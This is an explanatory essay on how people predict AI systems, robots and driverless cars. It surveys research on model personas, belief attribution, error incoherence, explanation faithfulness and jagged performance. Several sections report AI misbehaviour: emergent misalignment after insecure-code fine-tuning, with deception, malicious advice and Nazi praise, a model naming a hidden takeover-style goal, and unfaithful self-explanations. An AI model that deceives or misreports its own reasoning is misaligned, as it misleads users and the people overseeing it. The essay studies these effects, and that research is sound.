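Some behaviour of Claude models is hard to explain unless they draw on what they read in training. One that was running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person and was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another case, researchers wrote the start of a Claude model's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. It seems more likely that the model drew on what it had read about AI systems. Researchers have also found internal features that are active when people in a text are being sarcastic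 or secretive. Artificially strengthening one of these features makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too.

Other behaviour looks much less human. Language models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the author rather than the character. A character in a story may claim that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can attribute humanlike behaviour to the character and bizarre behaviour to the author's limitations. It also means that someone who knows the Assistant's character well can predict what it will attempt but not whether it will succeed.

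Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network is like a simulator with no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop, so knowing the character would not be enough to predict what it does. To show how hard it is to tell, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a probability problem and a very harmful task. The model had to continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant. It wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the experiment, the same model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that wasn't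 supposed to come from the Assistant, but this doesn't show that anything other than the Assistant has preferences.

### Beliefs that predict decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing a belief to a language model helps to predict its answers. The cases concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and nine language models answered 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient was ill.

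If a model acts on a belief, one number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. A large b means that the model switches sharply from no to yes once its belief passes a threshold, and a small b means that its choices are noisy. This is close to the role that β plays in inverse planning. They estimated a and b from one set of cases. Then, for new cases, they inferred z from the answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest.

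With the most capable models, this method put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weak models scored much lower. Predictions for the best models remained accurate on a kind of case that Smolin and Wilder had not used for the estimates. With these models, asking for a probability worked nearly as well as inferring z from all the other answers.

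The strongest models were also consistent between screening patients and betting on whether they were ill. A bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not is worth taking when the probability p of illness is above 1/3, because then 2p > 1 − p. So a model that follows an instruction to screen every patient whose probability of illness is above 1/3 should accept the bet for the same patients. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, but this gap largely disappeared in the strongest model.

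These results are good evidence that "it thinks the patient is probably ill" is a useful description of a capable language model. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the questions specified the decision to be made and often the payoffs too. Someone watching a robot at a junction has to infer its goals as well as its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's observer was also a statistical procedure with data from hundreds of earlier cases, and it only had to predict single decisions about a yes-or-no fact.

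### Errors that serve no goal

An observer can infer a mistaken goal from a system's errors only if the errors point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this is true of language models. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Three imaginary robots that should stop at a line show how this works, if error is the average squared distance from the line in metres:

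| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m past the line | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| On the line half the time, 2 m past it half the time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 m short half the time, 2 m past half the time | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If a robot always overshoots the line it is aiming for, an observer can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming that it is aiming for a different line. But no such assumption explains the errors of a robot that overshoots and undershoots equally.

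Hägele and colleagues gave language models the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Difficulty could explain some of this, since hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. The effect of model size was less consistent. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest.

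Hägele and colleagues conclude that AI failures on complex tasks will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to come from steady pursuit of the wrong goal. "I don't know" answers were not a simple cause of the inconsistency they found, since frontier models could express uncertainty by spreading probability over the options. Still, inconsistent answers don't imply inconsistent goals. A student who badly wants to pass an exam might guess differently each time she meets a question that is too hard. The researchers also consider their tasks' objectives well specified. They would expect bias, meaning consistent error, to dominate in more capable models if developers accidentally trained them towards the wrong objective. The commercial models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones could differ.

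Capable models are coherent in Smolin and Wilder's experiments but incoherent here, and another of their experiments suggests how both can be true. They had two models reason about each case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability five times after each run. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between runs. So a model can reach different conclusions on different runs and still act fairly consistently on the conclusion it has reached. Evidence from the same run generally gave better predictions than evidence from another run on the same case. Someone overseeing a long task would therefore benefit from checking what the model has concluded in the current run, as well as how it usually behaves.

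### Emergent misalignment

It is harder to predict how further training will change a model. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Owain Evans, who helped discover it, describes the work in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He and his colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, or fine-tuning, on conversations in which a user asks for code and the assistant, without saying so, supplies code with a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes deceived people, gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis.

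The researchers then changed the training data to find out what caused the misalignment. It went away when the code was secure, and mostly went away when the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for flawed examples for a computer security class. Weaker models were much less affected by the insecure code, possibly because they couldn't tell what was wrong with giving it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

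Before telling people about the result, Evans's team ran a small survey to see if anyone could predict it. Respondents did not expect it, but Evans gives no figures, so the survey is weak evidence. He also says that most researchers were surprised and that he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the result.

Estimates of how common the misbehaviour is vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 26.8% of the time from a model fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned.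 Rates near 30% look too high to be explained by scoring choices or harmless preferences, but the comparison is rough because the models and scoring methods differ.

According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning works a little like inverse planning, except that the model is inferring what sort of character the Assistant is:

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

Quietly giving a trusting beginner unsafe code is evidence that a person is malicious rather than a competent, ethical assistant. Training on such examples therefore makes the Assistant more like a malicious person, who would also do other bad things. If the user asked for unsafe code, supplying it shows only a willingness to follow instructions, which fits what happened with the security class. The prior helps explain why the change is so broad. Evans points out that an assistant who is malicious about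 Python code but ethical about everything else would have a very strange personality, and the training data would contain few examples of one.

Studies of models' internals provide some evidence for this. OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that is active for quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less misaligned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites further work which found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow change in behaviour.

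A rival explanation is that fine-tuning damages the safety training a model already had. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes this as erosion, and Gupta and colleagues object that many experiments don't rule it out. Their result with aesthetic preferences gives it some support. But not all fine-tuning is enough, since training GPT-4o on secure code didn't have a similar effect. Erosion could produce a low rate of misbehaviour after many kinds of unusual training, while a change of character produces the higher rates.

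### Prediction or hindsight

The persona model makes emergent misalignment seem almost obvious, which is a reason to be suspicious of the explanation. If GPT-4o had become sloppy instead of malicious, the model would have seemed to explain that just as well. Someone could have argued that unsafe code is mainly evidence of carelessness, because careless programmers are far more common than malicious ones.

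One can answer that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since the assistant puts a flaw into every answer. Suppose there are 19 careless programmers for every malicious one, and that a careless programmer would write an answer like this with probability 0.3 and a malicious one with probability 0.9. Each example then triples the odds of malice, and after three examples malice is more likely than carelessness, by 27 to 19. If the two probabilities were swapped, each example would make carelessness more likely instead. So the prediction depends on which probability is higher, and nobody seems to have estimated this before the experiment.

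The calculation also predicts too large a shift. After ten examples it would make malice practically certain, at least compared with carelessness, but the real models still give a mixture of normal and misaligned answers after far more training. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

The history doesn't support the persona model either. Marks and colleagues trace the idea to writers from 2022 onwards, so it was available before the discovery, but Evans knows of nobody who used it to predict the result. He also describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to test for dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended. The persona model can explain this too, but apparently nobody at Anthropic foresaw it.

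This account fits some later work better. If the Assistant's behaviour draws on descriptions of AI systems in the model's training data, then adding descriptions of badly behaved systems to the pre-training data should make it behave worse. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened, and in which adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

Predicting a system's behaviour may not require any psychology. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the test questions before fine-tuning. They used these recordings to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. A developer could use such a method to anticipate where misaligned answers will occur without knowing why.

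Supporters of the persona model could test it more fairly by publishing a prediction before anyone runs the experiment. Marks and colleagues offer a suitable one. Developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential could train it either to give users a false answer or to say openly that it can't reveal them. The persona model predicts that training it to give false answers would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

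## Communication, shared norms and explanations

People can tell each other what they plan to do, so they don't have to infer it entirely from behaviour. A driver who waves a pedestrian across tells her that he will let her cross, which she might not have guessed from watching his car slow down. But the wave only helps her if they both take it to mean the same thing and he has some reason to wait.

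### Common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. In their example, two pianists who want to play a duet have to settle on the same Mozart piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and loudness as they play. They start with a lot of shared information and update it from moment to moment.

Mutual knowledge requires two people to know the same thing and each to know that the other knows it. Suppose a driver and a pedestrian both know that the driver has right of way, but he can't tell whether she knows it. He slows down in case she steps out. She takes this as an offer to let her cross, and now neither knows who is going first.

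People build common ground through a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. One person says or signals something, and the other gives evidence of having understood, such as a nod or a sensible reply. They continue until they have enough evidence for their purposes. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people, Don and Michael, who are arranging to meet at a restaurant. Don needs less evidence that the message got through if he will be at the bar anyway and it doesn't matter when Michael arrives. People can exchange this evidence much faster in some media than in others.

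The officer at the intersection in May needed good evidence that he had been understood, because a misunderstanding could cause a crash. A human driver could have made eye contact, nodded, or looked puzzled, but the Waymo car only stopped.

People's reliance on common ground is easy to overestimate. The psychologist Boaz Keysar argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that an experiment must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. Otherwise the results may just show people using what they know, without considering who else knows it. A pedestrian at a red light probably doesn't think about what drivers know about her. She knows the rule and expects them to follow it, so a machine that reliably followed the rule would serve her just as well.

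### Conventions and promises

Many of these rules are conventions in the sense of the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed them in *Convention* (1969). Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each cares only about avoiding a collision:

| | The other keeps left | The other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| **Keep right** | 0 for each | 1 for each |

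If a driver thinks the other driver will keep left with probability p, keeping left has an expected payoff of p and keeping right has 1 − p, so he should keep left whenever p is above 1/2. The payoffs in the table are the same for both sides, but if everyone has kept left in the past, p is close to 1. Lewis calls a regularity a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, and if all of this is common knowledge. Conventions also strengthen with use. In Enfield's example, people expect to meet at Joe's at midday, and the convention becomes more entrenched each time they find each other there.

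A convention lets strangers predict each other without imagining themselves in each other's place or inferring any goal beyond a wish not to crash. A driverless car may have no expectations or preferences, so it may not be a party to a convention in Lewis's sense. This doesn't matter to a pedestrian as long as the car follows the convention. It matters more in unusual situations, where people extend a convention by asking what others would expect, and the car's software may have no comparable way to decide what to do.

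Conventions are stable because nobody gains by breaking them alone. When someone would gain by breaking an arrangement, people use promises, often backed by penalties. If a driver who ignores an officer faces a one-in-five chance of a £100 fine, the expected cost is £20, so the threat deters him only if going early is worth less than £20 to him. Promises also have some effect without penalties. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had anonymous pairs play a game once, in which the second player could give up some money, which would probably benefit the first. About 44% did so when the players could not communicate, and about 67% did when the second player could first send a message.

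Fines and guilt cannot deter a driverless car, so any assurance it displays comes from the company that runs it. Penalties mainly influence what people choose to do, and they do much less to prevent a driver, or a car's software, from failing to notice something.

### Regulating one another

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that people can understand one another largely because they make themselves and each other easier to understand. As Zawidzki explains in *Mindshaping* (2013), any behaviour fits a huge number of combinations of beliefs and desires. A man who walks into the rain without an umbrella may not have noticed the rain, may like getting wet, or may think that umbrellas bring bad luck. People nevertheless understand one another quickly and fairly well. Zawidzki argues that this is possible because they have already narrowed down the possibilities through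 imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, so most people around them want and believe roughly what others expect.

McGeer compares this to chess in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) and elsewhere. Someone who learns chess learns to make sense of other players' moves and to make moves that they can make sense of. Similarly, a man who tells his wife he will be home by six gives her grounds for a prediction, and then makes it come true by leaving work on time. If he is late, she will complain. Such complaints, and blame more generally, remind people what others expect of them.

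One objection is that people can predict some animals that follow no human norms, as a hiker may when she meets a bear. Another is that people need to interpret behaviour before they can tell whether it breaks a norm, so regulation can't come first. Zawidzki can answer that it takes little insight into someone's mind to see that he has jumped a queue. The bear example is harder to dismiss, though the hiker can probably predict much less about the bear than about a stranger in a queue. So norms seem to explain a good deal of people's success at predicting one another, but not all of it.

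If this is right, a machine can be hard to predict partly because the people around it can't correct it. A driver who creeps over a crossing may be more careful next time if a pedestrian glares or shouts. Shouting at a Waymo car probably has no such effect. Waymo's engineers can correct the whole fleet at once with a software update, but the pedestrian has no part in this and may not hear about it. AI assistants are easier for their users to correct. An assistant will often stop doing something when told to, though it may do it again in the next conversation if it keeps no record of the first.

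### Working with a machine

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for people and machines to work together. The parties have to agree to cooperate, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground.

The agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, is a commitment to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. It is usually tacit, and people use subtle signals to show that they are still taking part. A machine can't commit itself as a person does, but engineers can build in much of the behaviour that the compact requires, such as warning others when it can't continue. A driver who loses sight of the officer knows that he has lost contact with someone he was cooperating with, so he waits or looks for the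 officer. Engineers could program a car to wait too when its view of the officer is blocked.

A self-driving car and a pedestrian have to predict each other, and engineers have put a lot of work into the car's predictions. Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it harder for people to predict. An assistant that adjusts to its user's habits may behave differently next week, and she may then hesitate to rely on what she has learned about it.

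Machines often do best on directability. A person can usually stop a program or give it new instructions, and it won't resent this. But that person needs the authority and the means to do so. A robotaxi's passengers and remote staff have some control over it, while a bystander has almost none. The person giving directions can also make mistakes. In Austin, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

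Air traffic controllers have pilots read back instructions to establish common ground, and a language model can repeat instructions almost perfectly. But a correct readback is weaker evidence from a model than from a pilot, because a model's actions can differ from what it writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, reasoned its way to the right answer and then gave the wrong one. Checking what the machine does with an instruction is therefore safer than relying on its acknowledgement.

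### Pedestrians and driverless cars

An empty driver's seat may deprive pedestrians of less information than one might expect, because human drivers seldom signal to them. In *Road Users Rarely Use Explicit Communication When Interacting in Today's Traffic*, Yee Mun Lee and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters at six places in three European countries. Drivers rarely flashed their lights or honked, and neither drivers nor pedestrians used hand gestures much. The pedestrians who were questioned afterwards said they relied more on how the vehicle moved than on signals from the driver.

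*Ghost Driver* (2016), by Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the car seemed to be driving itself. The researchers recorded how 67 people dealt with the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but mostly coped without trouble, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

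Drivers' explicit signals may matter most in the few encounters where the rules don't determine who goes first. Those cases would barely affect a count of ordinary encounters, so neither study shows that drivers' signals are unimportant.

Carmakers and researchers have tried to replace these signals with external displays, such as light strips, symbols or text on the front of the car. Koen de Clercq and colleagues (2019) tested several in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-eight people in virtual reality held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. When a car was giving way, they felt safe for longer if it had a display. Text was the clearest and needed no learning. Michael Clamann and colleagues (2017) mounted displays on a real van for *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, but people still mostly went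 by familiar cues such as the van's distance and speed.

Pedestrians may also rely too much on a car's display. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 simulated crossings. The display normally lit up only when the car was going to give way. The first time it lit up and the car didn't stop, 35% of them walked into the road. People might be more careful on a real street, where they could be hurt. But a display that is nearly always right gives people good reason to stop checking the car's movement, which would have shown them that it wasn't stopping.

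Automated cars also have no standard way to signal to pedestrians. Debargha Dey and colleagues (2020) classified 70 different designs in *Taming the eHMI Jungle*. If a blue strip means "I am stopping" on one make of car and "I am driving myself" on another, pedestrians can't safely rely on it. A driver can direct a wave at one person by looking at them, whereas even a standard message on a bumper would be visible to everyone nearby.

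A display can help only with what the software has registered. In May, a "stopped for officer" sign would have shown the officer that the car had recognised his signal. If the sign had gone out when traffic hid him, people nearby might have guessed that the car was about to move. If it had stayed on when the part of the software that controls the wheels no longer registered him, it would have made things worse.

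### Predictable motion and legible motion

Since pedestrians rely mainly on movement, engineers can also try to make that movement more informative. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two ways to do this in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

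Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient movement, so they score the predictability of a path as exp(−cost). For legibility they use inverse planning, and average the probability that an observer gives the true goal G over the course of the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, because it is more useful to know the goal sooner.

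Suppose a robot has to go to one of two desks. Both are 4.8 m ahead, one 1.4 m to the left and the other 1.4 m to the right, so each is 5 m away in a straight line. Take cost to be distance in metres, and assume that the observer thinks the desks equally likely at first. Then

P(desk | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour)

where the detour is the distance travelled plus the shortest remaining distance to that desk, minus 5 m.

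The robot is going to the left-hand desk. If it takes the straight path, it is halfway there after 2.5 m. At that point the detour is zero for the left-hand desk and 0.69 m for the right-hand one, so the observer gives the left-hand desk a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.69), or 67%. If the robot instead swings out to the left, it passes through a point 1.8 m to the left and 2.4 m ahead before turning towards the desk. At that point the detours are 0.43 m and 2 m, and the probability is 83%.

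| Path to the left-hand desk | Length | Probability of that desk, halfway | Predictability relative to the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.00 m | 67% | 1 |
| Swings out to the left | 5.43 m | 83% | 0.65 |

The curved path is more legible, because someone who doesn't know where the robot is going can work it out sooner, but less predictable, because someone who does know would expect it to go straight there. Dragan and colleagues also tested this with videos of a person, a simple simulated robot and a robot with arms, and viewers recognised the goal sooner from the legible motion.

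If a robot exaggerates its movement too much, an observer may stop believing that it is going to either desk. The calculation can't show this because it allows for only two goals. An observer who also considered a third desk further left, or a faulty wheel, would find the wide swing less helpful.

Human drivers already exaggerate their movements to show that they are giving way. Malte Risto and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces*, describe drivers who do this by slowing down early or stopping well short of the line. A driverless car can easily do the same, though its trip will take slightly longer.

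### Do explanations help people predict a system?

Robots can show their goals through movement, and language models can also explain their decisions in words, though these explanations may not accurately describe how the model reached them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of such explanations, meaning how well they match the process that produced the answer, depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so a single run is poor evidence of faithfulness.

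Even an explanation that isn't faithful could help someone predict what the model will do next. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets an observer infer the system's output on related inputs that she hasn't seen it handle. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. A reader would infer that the model will also say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled her about the model, even though both answers are correct.

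*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) formally describes the usual test, which has two phases. A model M receives an input x and gives an answer y with an explanation e. The researchers then choose a related input x′ and record the model's answer to it, y′.

1. In phase 1, the observer sees x, y and x′, and predicts y′.
2. In phase 2, she sees the same things plus the explanation e, and predicts y′ again.

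The gain is a participant's accuracy in phase 2 minus their accuracy in phase 1. Without phase 1, a high score might only mean that the model was easy to predict. Limpijankit and colleagues had no such baseline when people checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations against its later outputs. Between 81% and 89% of what the explanations implied appeared in its news summaries, compared with 51% to 59% in its medical advice. The explanations therefore described the model's behaviour better for news summaries than for medical advice, but these results don't measure how much the explanations would help a reader.

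In a January 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanations, then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and they became much more confident. The gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, with 100 for each of seven kinds of alteration. It could be chance, depending on how many predictions changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Thinking about each question a second time may also have helped a little.

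The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, GPT-4 mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and the follow-up asked about guaranteed lunches. An explanation helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations made predictions worse. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some other workers, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

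This modest result is consistent with Schuff and colleagues' finding that explanations did not improve participants' predictions of a simple classifier's behavior. These are only two experiments, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so better explanations from newer systems might help more.

### When models do the predicting

Most researchers use other language models as the observer to save money, and their results vary much more. Hong and Roth's January study used a weaker and a stronger model as judges. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short profiles and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. They then altered one or two details of each profile and had five other models predict whether the answer would change.

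Karvonen, Ong and colleagues chose harder cases in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour and find its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Judges saw the original conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. The researchers also trained two models on the investigator's findings to see whether this improved the models' explanations.

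| System and task | Judge | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, general-knowledge questions | Weaker model | About +31 points |
| Three models, general-knowledge questions | Stronger model | About +15 points |
| 18 models, judgements from short profiles | Five models | +4 to +11 points |
| Two models before training, unexpected behaviour | Five models | No improvement |
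| Two models after training, unexpected behaviour | Five models | Better for the weakest judges, worse for the strongest |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne's because the tasks differ. A model that judges a patient from eight or nine listed facts can name the ones that mattered, and any change to the profile involves a fact on the list. When a model makes an odd mistake in a long conversation, almost anything in the conversation could be the cause, and the model has to pick out the right detail.

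The baselines also differ. In the January study, the judge in phase 1 saw only a yes or a no, so an explanation gave it a lot of information about the question as well as the model. Karvonen and colleagues' judges had already read the model's full response. Other results support the idea that much of the benefit comes from information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth tested models that answered questions about a passage of text. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and found that the original explanations were only slightly better.

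Differences between the models probably matter less. Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18, including six from the Qwen 3 family, which also includes one of the August study's two models. Training does matter, and it can backfire. After training, the August study's Qwen 3 model gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. In a separate test, a user added an opinion to a question about who had behaved badly in a dispute. The trained model said the opinion had swayed it in 84% of the cases where it had, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. Its explanations were therefore almost no evidence of whether the opinion had swayed it.

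The effect of an explanation also depends on the judge's ability. A strong judge already predicts well without help, so a good explanation can improve its accuracy less and a bad one can reduce it more. The weaker judge's very large gains in January may also have another cause. Before it saw an explanation, its accuracy on one kind of question was only 40.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. It was allowed to say that it couldn't infer an answer, so explanations may have raised its score partly by leading it to guess instead.

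Explanations that help on average can still mislead. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five judges to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

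Researchers who use model judges often treat the results as an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does so explicitly, citing earlier evidence that the two correlate. The January study gives reason to doubt this estimate, because its model judge and human volunteers made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

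Model judges may also make little use of the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, on test sets where the classifier was right in exactly half the cases. A judge that always gave the correct answer would therefore score 50%. With no explanations or examples, judges scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, judges scored 71.2% with either of two explanation methods, although one described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other with "Scholarship" and "Professor".

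## Generalising from observed successes and failures

People can also predict a system from its record. Someone who has watched an assistant answer ten questions will have some idea of how it will do on the eleventh, even if she doesn't know how it works and ignores its explanations. But she has to decide how far to generalise from one task to another. People have a rule for this that works fairly well when they predict each other, and several experiments suggest that they apply it to machines too.

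### The ability model

A maths teacher will worry more about a pupil who can't add 7 and 5 than about one who can't finish a hard geometry problem. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls the reasoning behind this the ability model. The model gives each agent a single level of ability, θ, and each task a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and that failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability. Designers of standardised tests use similar models to estimate pupils' proficiency.

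Say that half of all pupils are strong and half are weak. Strong pupils solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. Before she has seen any of his work, the teacher should give a new pupil a 40% chance of solving a hard problem. One result changes her estimate as follows:

| First result | Chance that he is strong | Chance that he solves the next hard problem |
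|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 20% | 28% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 54% | 42% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

Now suppose the teacher is assessing a program whose failures are unrelated to what pupils find hard, and perhaps depend on how the question is worded. If she starts with no idea of its overall success rate, the rule Dawes gave for estimating a proportion applies here too. Her estimate should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 after one failure or rise to 2/3 after one success, whether the problem was easy or hard for people. If she used the ability model instead, she would give up on the program too quickly after a silly mistake and expect too much of it after an impressive success.

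### Jagged performance

Many AI systems succeed at tasks that people find hard and fail at tasks that people find easy, which is known as jagged performance. Dreyfuss and Raux note, for example, that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The term comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who gave management consultants GPT-4 for realistic work. GPT-4 improved the consultants' results on many tasks, but on a similar-looking task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it.

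Performance can be uneven in other ways too. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier findings that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, that more reasoning can lower accuracy, and that accuracy can collapse once problems become complex enough. An observer who relied on her experience of people would probably fail to predict any of these, since people usually do better when they think for longer.

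Jaggedness, or uneven performance across tasks, matters less if users can find out which tasks a system does poorly. In Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), people's use of a system depends on both its average quality and whether they can identify the tasks it does reliably.

### Forecasting ChatGPT's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply the ability model to a machine and judge difficulty by how hard tasks are for humans. They call this human projection. It resembles the projection discussed earlier, except that people project what is hard for humans in general, not just their own reactions.

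Researchers gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, collecting about 42 answers per problem on average. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with about two thirds for people, and it failed on roughly a fifth of the problems whether they were easy or hard for people. Difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success.

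Participants in another group each tried ten of the problems and forecast how likely either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) was to have got them right. They earned more if their forecasts were accurate.

| | Forecasts about a person | Forecasts about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 80% |
| Easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% |
| Hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% |
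| Fall for every 10 points of difficulty | 6.7 points | 3.2 points |

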